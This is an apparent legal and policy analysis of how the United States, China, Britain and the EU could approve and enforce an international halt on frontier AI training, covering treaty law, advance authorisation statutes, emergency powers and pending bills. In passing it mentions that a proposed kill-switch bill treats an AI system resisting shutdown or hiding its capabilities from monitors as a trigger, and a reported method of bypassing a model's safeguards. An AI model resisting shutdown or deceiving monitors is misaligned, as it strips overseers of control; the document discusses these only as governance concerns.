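An American law of 1961 restricts how the government can accept limits on weapons. Its current text is section 2573 in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It forbids, under any act of Congress, action that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or an agreement that Congress authorises by further legislation.

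Whether section 2573 covers an AI halt depends largely on the word "armaments". The chapter's definition of arms control (published by govinfo) covers "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" but does not define "armaments". A company's general-purpose model is not obviously an armament, even if the armed forces later buy access to it. If a halt covered only commercial training, the president's lawyers could reasonably argue that the section did not apply.

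That argument would be much weaker for a halt that covered military laboratories. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans development "by any means", which would include work by the armed forces. Limits on the Pentagon's own chips and models would be easy to describe as limits on armaments, and if AI is as important to future wars as both governments think, those limits would be militarily significant. The word "significant" leaves some room for argument, because the section covered any reduction or limit until Congress added that qualification in 1994.

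A president might also try to avoid the section by relying on the Constitution instead of a statute, since the ban covers action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". But the president would then be acting against a policy that Congress had written into law, and courts are least sympathetic to presidents who do that.

Section 2573 is therefore mainly an obstacle to a halt agreed by the president alone. It does not require a treaty, since Congress can authorise the agreement by statute, as it did with the SALT I Interim Agreement. The Senate has sometimes been stricter, declaring when it approved treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons that it would consider militarily significant arms agreements only as treaties. Such declarations do not repeal section 2573, but they suggest that some senators would oppose a halt statute on principle.

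A law that authorised a halt agreement in advance would probably count as "further affirmative legislation", but an opponent could argue that Congress must approve the particular agreement after seeing it. Drafters could remove most of the doubt by stating in the law that it satisfies the requirement in section 2573.

### How easily a later president could leave

Few people dispute that US presidents can end agreements that they or their predecessors made alone. For most of the past century, presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. When members of Congress sued President Carter over his decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end treaties.

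The US Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992 without opposition, and President Trump ordered withdrawal from it in January 2026. The formal notice followed on February 27 and takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by two legal scholars in Just Security, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid, so a future president could rejoin without another vote. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) treats both leaving and rejoining as a legal grey zone. If the 1992 consent does remain valid, one Senate vote for a standby halt treaty could serve several presidents, including one who took office after a predecessor had withdrawn.

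An agreement approved by statute may be harder to leave than a treaty. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, concluded in 2018 that a president could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress because no law restricted withdrawal, which implies that Congress can restrict it. But in 2020 the same office decided that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before a president left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. A future administration might extend the 2020 reasoning to agreements approved by statute, so it is uncertain whether they would be harder to leave. Congress can also force an exit, as it did in 1986 when it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the government to end an air services agreement with South Africa.

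Whatever the route, leaving the agreement would not by itself repeal an American law. If Congress had banned large training runs by statute, the ban would continue until Congress lifted it or it ended under its own terms. Other governments might reasonably find such a statute more reassuring than a withdrawal clause.

### Authorising an agreement before it exists

The US Congress has long authorised the executive branch to make international agreements before they are negotiated. In 1792, for example, it authorised the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices. Two modern procedures are closer to what a halt agreement would need.

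Under trade promotion authority, which began as "fast track" in 1974, Congress promises a quick vote on trade agreements. It sets objectives for the talks and requires the president to consult it during them. Under the version passed in 2015, the president had to give 90 days' notice before opening negotiations and again before signing. Both houses then had to vote within 90 session days of receiving the bill to carry out the agreement. A simple majority was enough to pass it because the law limited debate. Congress could not amend the bill, so the foreign government knew that the deal would be accepted or rejected as signed. The 2015 version expired in July 2021.

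The promised vote is not guaranteed, because the timetable is a rule of each house, and either house can change its own rules. In April 2008, the House suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia two days after President George W. Bush submitted it. The agreement did not take effect until 2012.

Civil nuclear cooperation agreements go further, because they can take effect without any vote. They are called 123 agreements after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lists nine conditions, including international inspections and a promise not to use American nuclear material in weapons. The president submits a signed agreement, and Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes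 two thirds of both houses. Congress must vote to approve an agreement that fails any condition, which gives negotiators a strong reason to meet all nine.

The United States used this procedure for a 123 agreement with China that was signed in April 2015 and took effect 199 days later. Congress can still slow an agreement that it accepts. An earlier agreement with China, signed in 1985, took effect within the year, but Congress barred exports under it until the president had certified several points about Chinese nuclear policy, and no president did so until 1998.

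Authorizing agreements in advance does not guarantee speed either. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American companies. Congress has 180 days to object to each agreement. The first, with the United Kingdom, entered into force three years after it was signed, and the review period accounted for only a small part of that time.

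### What a halt statute could contain

A halt law could combine the nuclear conditions with the trade timetable but change their order, so that a temporary agreement takes effect immediately and Congress reviews it afterwards. The numbers in this outline are only illustrative:

1. **Partner:** China accepts the same limits and starts on the same day.
2. **Scope:** The halt covers training above a compute threshold. A named technical body may revise the threshold within a range that Congress has fixed.
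3. **Checks:** Inspectors, or monitoring equipment that both sides have approved, are at the largest data centres within fourteen days.
4. **Finding:** The president certifies in writing that one of the listed dangers exists, and gives Congress the evidence, in secret if necessary.
5. **Length:** The agreement lapses after 90 days unless both houses approve a longer one. They must vote by day 60, without amendments or unlimited debate.
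6. **Expiry:** The authority ends after four years unless Congress renews it.

If negotiators had already agreed on a text, Congress could attach it to a law authorising the president to sign that text and no other. Members would know what they were approving, and China would know what the president could accept. A law that only listed conditions for an agreement would leave more to settle during a crisis, but Congress could pass it before China had agreed to anything.

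Unless officials could also order American developers to stop on day 1, the United States would be in breach almost immediately.

### Objections to approving a halt early

Opponents would say that Congress was handing the president the legislative power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The Supreme Court requires any law that delegates authority to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, but it has rarely struck down a law on this ground, and it has been lenient in foreign affairs. In 1892 it upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports from countries whose tariffs he found unreasonable. In 1936 it upheld a resolution that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help to restore peace. In 2025 it applied the same lenient test to a programme of telephone subsidies.

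A halt law would have a good chance of being upheld under these cases if it named the danger, the threshold and the time limit. A law that let the president stop "dangerous AI" whenever it seemed wise would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts have also become reluctant to read vast economic powers into vague wording, as when the Supreme Court limited the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power stations in 2022. A longer, more specific law would therefore be safer.

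Another objection is that members elected in one year would be imposing a halt on the voters of a later one. A later Congress could repeal the law, however, and American courts would apply a newer statute over an older treaty, though the country would still be breaking its promise to the other parties. But repeal takes both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Supporters of the halt would only have to block a repeal, whereas without the law they would have to win every vote needed to approve a halt during a crisis.

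The objection is more persuasive as a point about consent, because members who approved a halt in 2027 could not know what AI would be doing for hospitals, employers or the armed forces in 2031. An expiry date and a vote by day 60 would make the approval more current but give the other side less certainty. A Chinese negotiator would notice that the House of Representatives could end the halt two months after it began.

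### The Chinese, British and European routes

China's constitution gives the State Council, the government's top executive body, the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese laws, and any agreement that its parties have made subject to ratification. Other significant agreements need only the State Council's approval.

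A halt agreement would probably go to the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, because it would have great political weight and might require changes to Chinese law. The committee can act quickly. It normally meets every two months, but in July 2023 it held a special session with one day's notice and removed the foreign minister. The Communist Party's leadership would make the important decision beforehand, and the committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi Jinping supported. The committee could also act in advance, since China's Legislation Law allows it to delegate some lawmaking to the State Council, normally for no more than five years.

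This makes Chinese approval quicker than American approval but harder for outsiders to rely on, because no independent court or opposition party could hold the leadership to a vote the committee took three years earlier.

In the United Kingdom, ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, but Parliament can object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister can ratify a treaty only after it has been before Parliament for 21 sitting days. This usually takes at least five weeks, and much longer if the summer recess intervenes. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can try again, but the Commons can keep blocking the treaty. The House of Lords can only delay it.

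Section 22 of the act lets a minister ratify a treaty without the wait if the minister thinks the case is exceptional and neither house has already voted against the treaty. The minister must publish the treaty and explain the reasons to Parliament, either before ratification or as soon as practicable afterwards. An AI emergency would be a natural use of this power. However, ratification does not change British law, so stopping a company in London would require either an existing power or a new act.

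The European Union makes international agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises negotiations, and the European Commission usually conducts them. The Council then decides whether to sign the agreement and later whether to conclude it, in most fields by a qualified majority. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement sets up institutions or covers matters on which the Parliament normally legislates, and a halt agreement could easily do both. In urgent cases, the Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for that consent.

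Article 218 also lets the Council authorise its negotiator in advance to approve certain later changes to the agreement, such as a revised compute threshold. The Council can decide by itself what position the EU will take in a body created by the agreement, so activation would not have to go back to the Parliament.

The main risk in Europe is a dispute over who has the power to agree. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so lawyers might conclude that the EU and all 27 members must ratify the agreement. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in October 2016, needed approval at both levels. Eight years later, several national parliaments had still not ratified it, though most of it had been in use since 2017.

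### Provisional application

The Canadian agreement was in use because the parties had applied most of it provisionally. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states do this if the treaty provides for it or they agree in some other way. The duties are binding, but unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state can end its own by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

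New START shows how to apply only part of a treaty provisionally. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, lists the provisions that applied from the day of signing. These required the United States and Russia to set up a joint commission, notify each other of missile launches, and not interfere with each other's satellites and other means of observation. Within 45 days, they also had to exchange diagrams of the sites that inspectors might visit. Inspections and regular data exchanges did not begin until the treaty was ratified.

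A halt treaty could follow the same pattern. Once they signed, governments would open the incident channel, start their chip registers and exchange plans of the largest data centres, but the duty to stop training would not yet apply. They could also agree to apply the halt itself provisionally in an emergency. That would be faster but legally riskier, because the duty would take effect before legislatures had consented to it.

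In the United States, provisional application needs some other legal basis, either a statute or the president's own powers. It can last a long time if it requires no domestic changes. President Carter submitted a maritime boundary agreement with Cuba to the Senate in 1978, and the Senate never approved it. Mulligan reports that the two governments have kept it in use through a series of two-year executive agreements. But a halt would require companies to give up their business, which the boundary agreement did not. An advance authorisation law could provide the legal basis for a halt by expressly permitting provisional application.

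The most expensive dispute over provisional application concerned the Russian oil company Yukos. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in December 1994 but never ratified it. Under Article 45, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally "to the extent" that doing so was not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations. From 2003 the Russian authorities imposed enormous tax bills on Yukos, jailed its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and sold its main production business. The company was bankrupt by 2006. Its majority shareholders claimed compensation before an arbitration tribunal in The Hague.

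The case depended on what "to the extent" meant. Russia argued that each article applied only if Russian law allowed it, and that Russian law did not let arbitrators decide claims like these. The shareholders argued that if Russian law permitted provisional application at all, the whole treaty applied. The tribunal agreed with the shareholders and in 2014 awarded them about $50 billion. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016 on this point, and an appeal court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, almost 31 years after Russia signed the treaty.

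Negotiators of a halt should avoid a general exception that excuses governments from provisional application wherever it conflicts with national law. A government that regretted stopping could search its statutes for a conflict and claim that the duty had never applied. A safer approach is to list the articles that apply provisionally, as New START did, and have each government confirm before signing that its law permits them. Negotiators should also set a notice period for ending provisional application. The Energy Charter Treaty required 60 days' notice. Without such a rule, a government could end provisional application immediately by sending a letter.

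### How long each route has taken

The table shows the number of days from signature until each agreement bound its parties, except for the New START extension, which is counted from the day the two governments exchanged notes. The Paris Agreement is included because the United States and China joined it on the same day in September 2016 by different routes. President Obama acted alone, while China joined through a Standing Committee vote. Both countries joined 134 days after signing, then waited for the treaty to take effect. The submarine agreement let the United States and the United Kingdom share secret reactor information with Australia, and legislatures in all three countries had a chance to review the agreement.

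| Route | Agreement | Signed | Binding | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | START | July 31, 1991 | December 5, 1994 | 1,223 |
| US treaty | New START | April 8, 2010 | February 5, 2011 | 303 |
| US treaty | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 26, 1972 | October 3, 1972 | 130 |
| US statute after signing | NAFTA | December 17, 1992 | January 1, 1994 | 380 |
| US statute after signing | SALT I Interim Agreement | May 26, 1972 | October 3, 1972 | 130 |
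| US advance authority | UK data agreement | October 3, 2019 | October 3, 2022 | 1,096 |
| US advance authority | China nuclear cooperation | April 13, 2015 | October 29, 2015 | 199 |
| US advance authority, UK 21-day rule | Submarine reactor information | November 22, 2021 | February 8, 2022 | 78 |
| US president alone, Chinese Standing Committee | Paris Agreement | April 22, 2016 | November 4, 2016 | 196 |
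| US president alone | Vietnam peace agreement | January 27, 1973 | January 27, 1973 | 0 |
| Clause in a ratified treaty | New START extension | January 26, 2021 | February 3, 2021 | 8 |
| Technical agreement under a ratified treaty | New START missile test data | February 7, 2012 | February 7, 2012 | 0 |
| EU and UK, provisional application | Post-Brexit trade agreement | December 30, 2020 | January 1, 2021 | 2 |
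| EU and UK, full entry into force | The same | December 30, 2020 | May 1, 2021 | 122 |

Approval times varied widely within each route because the calendar and the politics often mattered more than the procedure. START, which Finke considers perhaps the closest existing treaty to an agreement limiting AI, was the slowest of all. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, and four successor states had to take on its duties. NAFTA had a fixed starting date, and the British Parliament passed the law for the post-Brexit trade agreement in a single day because the old arrangements expired the next night.

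The New START extension is the closest parallel to activating a standby agreement. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, so President Biden did not need another Senate vote. Russian law required parliament's approval, and officials had warned that this might take weeks or months, but Reif and Bugos (2021) report in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* that each chamber approved the extension in less than a day. The notes exchanged to extend the treaty, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), are only a few paragraphs long because everything else was already in the treaty.

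Even so, the two countries completed the extension only two days before the treaty would have expired. The Trump administration had spent months asking for extra conditions, which Russia refused. The Senate's advance consent let Biden extend the treaty quickly, but it had not required Trump to do so.

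## What national law could stop AI training on the day a halt begins?

A halt agreement binds governments, but companies do most frontier training, so each government needs a power under its own law to order them to stop. China's government could probably stop a company within a day. British ministers have broad emergency powers that they can use for up to thirty days at a time. The European Union can take a dangerous model off the market but has no clear power over training. In the United States, no existing law clearly allows the government to stop a company from using its own staff to train a model in an American data centre.

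The gap in American law matters most because American companies hold most of the computing power. A president could try to use an older law and hope that companies obeyed before a court ruled, which is roughly what happened in June 2026.

### Four American laws

| Law | What has to happen first | What the government can then do | Does it reach training inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
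| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department decides that an item needs a licence | Forbid exports, including the release of technology to foreigners in the US | Only indirectly |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or prohibit dealings in property with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign link |
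| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president finds that action is necessary for national defence | Put government orders first and direct the use of materials and facilities | Perhaps, but no court has tested it |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | The president proclaims a war or national emergency | Close or take over some communications equipment | Probably not |

**Export controls** are the only one of the four that the government has used to switch off a frontier model. On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it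 withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. That speed would suit a halt, but the legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code, so the exchange is hard to call an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, but it covered foreigners from every country. One company sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls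 a week later.

A training run is even less like an export. If American citizens train a model in Texas and the weights stay there, nothing has crossed a border. The department could make training harder by requiring a licence for each foreign researcher who handles the weights or code. It could also block a company's foreign sales until the company agreed to stop training. Export law would be more useful against a developer that tried to move its training abroad, since weights or advanced chips would then have to leave the country.

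Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. A developer would therefore have to argue that the department had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as restraints on free speech. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* argues that the government would have a stronger case for restricting model weights, because they direct a computer's operations and humans cannot read them.

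Under the **International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)**, the U.S. president may declare an emergency and then "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs, because none of the nine presidential actions it lists includes raising revenue. This reasoning would weaken a halt order less than it did the tariffs, because prohibiting a transaction is on the list.

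Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also held that a president who claims a power of great economic importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, even in an emergency. This part of Roberts's opinion had no majority, but the three could raise the same objection to a president who shut down frontier training. The three dissenters would have read the act more broadly in foreign affairs, so a halt that carried out an agreement with China might have a better chance in court than one the president ordered alone.

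The act's requirement of a foreign link is a bigger problem. Japan's SoftBank is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and a president could argue that this gives a foreign national an interest in the company's property. A court might find that link too weak to justify stopping work in California. The threat must also come largely from abroad. A dangerous Chinese model would meet that test, but an American model that had escaped its developer probably would not. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok.

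**The Defense Production Act** comes closest to covering domestic training because it doesn't require a foreign link. Title I of the act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could use these powers against dangerous models by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or by ordering the rest to prioritize other work.

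Either method would use a law about increasing production to stop production. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the act mainly to speed up the supply of masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that an order is harder to defend the less it resembles a demand for priority access to an existing product. An order to stop developing a product would bear very little resemblance to that. Rozenshtein expected a company facing an order under the act to comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and to ask a court within days to block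 the order temporarily. The maximum penalty is only $10,000 and a year in prison, which might not deter a company close to finishing its most valuable model.

The Defense Production Act might not be in force when a halt begins. It lapsed from October to November 2025 (Taxpayers for Common Sense), and agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*). Congress then extended most of the act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it for five more years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). The bill would also limit control over the general civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

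Section 708 of the act does not expire and could help if the companies were willing to stop. It lets them make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and protects them from antitrust suits for carrying those out. The Institute for Law & AI mentions a joint pause in larger training runs as a possible use, though a company that refused to join could keep training. The government would have to prepare such an agreement early, since officials took about three months to set one up for medical supplies in 2020.

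**Section 706 of the Communications Act** lets the president close radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves in a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of a device could arguably cover the computers in a data centre. But the device must also be suitable as a navigation aid at a distance of more than five miles, which would be hard to show for a rack of AI chips. A separate power over wired networks requires a war or the threat of one. Even cutting a data centre off from the internet would not stop training, because the chips inside could keep running. President Franklin Roosevelt used the section in December 1941 to bring radio under government control, but no president has used it to close a data centre.

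A president without a suitable law could claim an inherent power to act. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

Officials can also ask AI companies to stop training voluntarily. The Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Requests are quick and need no legal basis, but if even one company refused during a halt, the United States could be in breach of the agreement.

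### Would the government have to pay the companies?

Under the Fifth Amendment, courts usually order compensation when officials seize property, but much less often when they only forbid a use of it.

In two cases from the Second World War, the Supreme Court treated seizing a mine differently from ordering one to close. The government took possession of a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and the Court later made it pay for the operating losses. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken over the mines.

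An AI halt would look more like the gold mine order if companies kept their chips and could use them for permitted work. A long halt would not necessarily be a taking either. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically one. A nuclear case is an even closer parallel. President Carter stopped commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel in 1977 because of the risk that plutonium would spread, and the owners of a nearly finished plant in South Carolina sued for their losses. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1988.

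An order to hand over chips or delete a finished model would give companies a much better claim for compensation. Even a strong claim would not delay the halt, because the usual remedy is money, which a special court awards afterwards. Congress could still compensate companies that had done nothing wrong, perhaps for wages and electricity contracts, since they might then resist the order less.

### Laws that wait for a condition

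Congress could fill the gap before a crisis by passing a contingent statute, a law whose powers or duties begin when a stated condition is met. The president or an agency determines when that condition has been met.

The 1890 tariff law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Field v. Clark* (1892) worked this way. It exempted sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods from duty, but once the president found a country's tariffs unreasonable, it became "his duty" to suspend the exemption. The law already set the rates that would then apply. The Court reasoned that the president only had to identify the event, and that Congress had already decided what would follow.

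In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that left the president more to work out. The 1922 law told him to adjust a duty, by no more than half, when it failed to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge had used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six. The Court's opinion introduced the "intelligible principle" test. The case would support letting a technical body revise the compute threshold by a set method.

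In 1935 the Court struck down a law that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress had not stated when the president should do so. A halt statute therefore needs a definite condition. The law in the 1892 case is a useful model because its condition was the conduct of a foreign government. Congress could require American developers to stop once the president certified that China had ordered its own developers to do the same.

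### What a halt statute would need

Congress could put these clauses in the same law that approves the agreement with China, or pass them separately. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Trigger: the president certifies that the parties have activated the agreement, or finds in writing that an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, one of a list of harms.
2. Covered activity: all training above the compute threshold, including runs already under way. The law applies to developers, cloud companies, data centre owners and government laboratories.
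3. Orders: developers save their work, stop within six hours, keep their logs, and leave chips and weights where they are. Inspectors can enter the same day.
4. Penalties: daily fines rise with a company's total revenue, and executives who knowingly defy an order can go to prison.
5. Review: a court hears any challenge within ten days, while the order stays in force.
6. Expiry: an order based only on the president's finding lapses after 14 days unless Congress extends it, and one under the agreement ends when the agreement does.

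Either of two events can trigger the law because each covers cases the other would miss. If the law started only with the agreement, the president could not use it when talks with China had failed and an American model was escaping. A law that required an incident involving an American company would not let the president halt American training after an accident in China, even though the agreement might require that halt.

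Officials would have a second way to enforce an order if it covered data centre owners as well as developers. If a developer refused to stop, the owner could cut the power to the machines. An order that bound only the developer would be weaker when the developer rented its chips.

### Bills in Congress

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving any agency the power to stop frontier training. Several bills would regulate frontier models or let an agency shut them down, but only one would pause development.

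| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Require government tests before release | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
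| A Senate kill-switch bill | Senator Kennedy | Require companies to build a kill switch | Quick passage blocked in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Require disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Sponsors revising it in November 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Unveiled in September 2026 |

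The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create the most developed shutdown power. After finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. Covered incidents include an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding what it can do from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer intending it. The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and inspectors could check.

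A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. Asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, or at most $600 million over 30 days. A developer that expected to earn billions from finishing a model first might decide to pay the fines and keep training.

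This power would be poorly suited to a halt. It covers only systems that a company already offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would miss a new model still in training. An order would apply only to the company responsible for the incident, so its competitors could continue. The power also can't be used until an incident has happened outside a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, whereas California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

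*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is mainly about oversight, but a halt law could borrow its definition of a frontier developer. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, so the definition applies even before the training run has produced one.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The government could use the testing requirement to delay a model's release but not its training.

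A bill from Sanders and Casar would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model. The United States would pause without waiting for China, a step some people in the industry oppose. The department would also have to help pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence.

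Each of these bills faced obstacles. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Mark (2026) reported in *AI kill switch bill is dead* that Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the Senate bill quickly. The title overstates the setback, because the bill could still pass through the slower, regular process after such an objection. Lieu wanted the House bill passed before the session ended and was due to join the Democratic leadership in January, when the party takes control of the House. Even then, the bill would have to pass the Senate and survive a possible veto.

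The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. In early August it reportedly finished a framework for frontier developers but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. A company that joined such an arrangement could presumably choose to leave it.

### China, Britain and the European Union

China has the broadest powers. Its revised Emergency Response Law, in effect since November 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. Depending on the type of emergency, officials can restrict the use of equipment, close sites and suspend business activity that might make the harm worse. The revision requires them to choose proportionate measures and pay fair compensation for property they requisition.

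AI is not one of the law's categories, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines set four levels of severity and follow the law's four phases, from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and security, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development remain underdeveloped.

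The lack of a specific rule would probably not delay an order from Beijing. China's 2021 campaign against bitcoin mining is a good precedent because it also required switching off large numbers of specialised chips. National leaders announced the crackdown in May, and provinces ordered mines to close in the following weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing in July. By September it was back to about a fifth, apparently because miners had resumed in secret. The government gave the order quickly but had more trouble keeping the machines off, so the United States would still want inspectors.

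The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with nearly the same force as an act of Parliament. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the United Kingdom, but it can start abroad and need not have happened yet. Ministers could therefore respond to a dangerous training run in another country by stopping similar work in London. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak.

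Britain's emergency regulations can ban specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after thirty days regardless, though ministers can make new ones. The longest prison sentence for disobeying them is three months. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on other laws. An agreement with other countries would not count as an emergency by itself, so Britain would need a separate statute to join a halt before the danger was clear.

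The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Commission can demand information, test the model and require its provider to reduce serious risks, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

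These powers protect the European market and do not generally cover research and development before a model goes on sale. A company could therefore finish training a dangerous model as long as it did not offer the model in Europe. The act also excludes military uses. It would still help officials find large runs, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. To stop one of those runs, European governments would have to rely on their national emergency laws or pass a new EU law.

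### Safeguards against misuse

A government with the power to stop any company's most valuable work could also use that power to punish the company. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic by secret letter while the two were in a bitter dispute over military contracts. The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a method of bypassing the model's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

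Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein drew a similar conclusion and called on Congress to set standards and a defined process.

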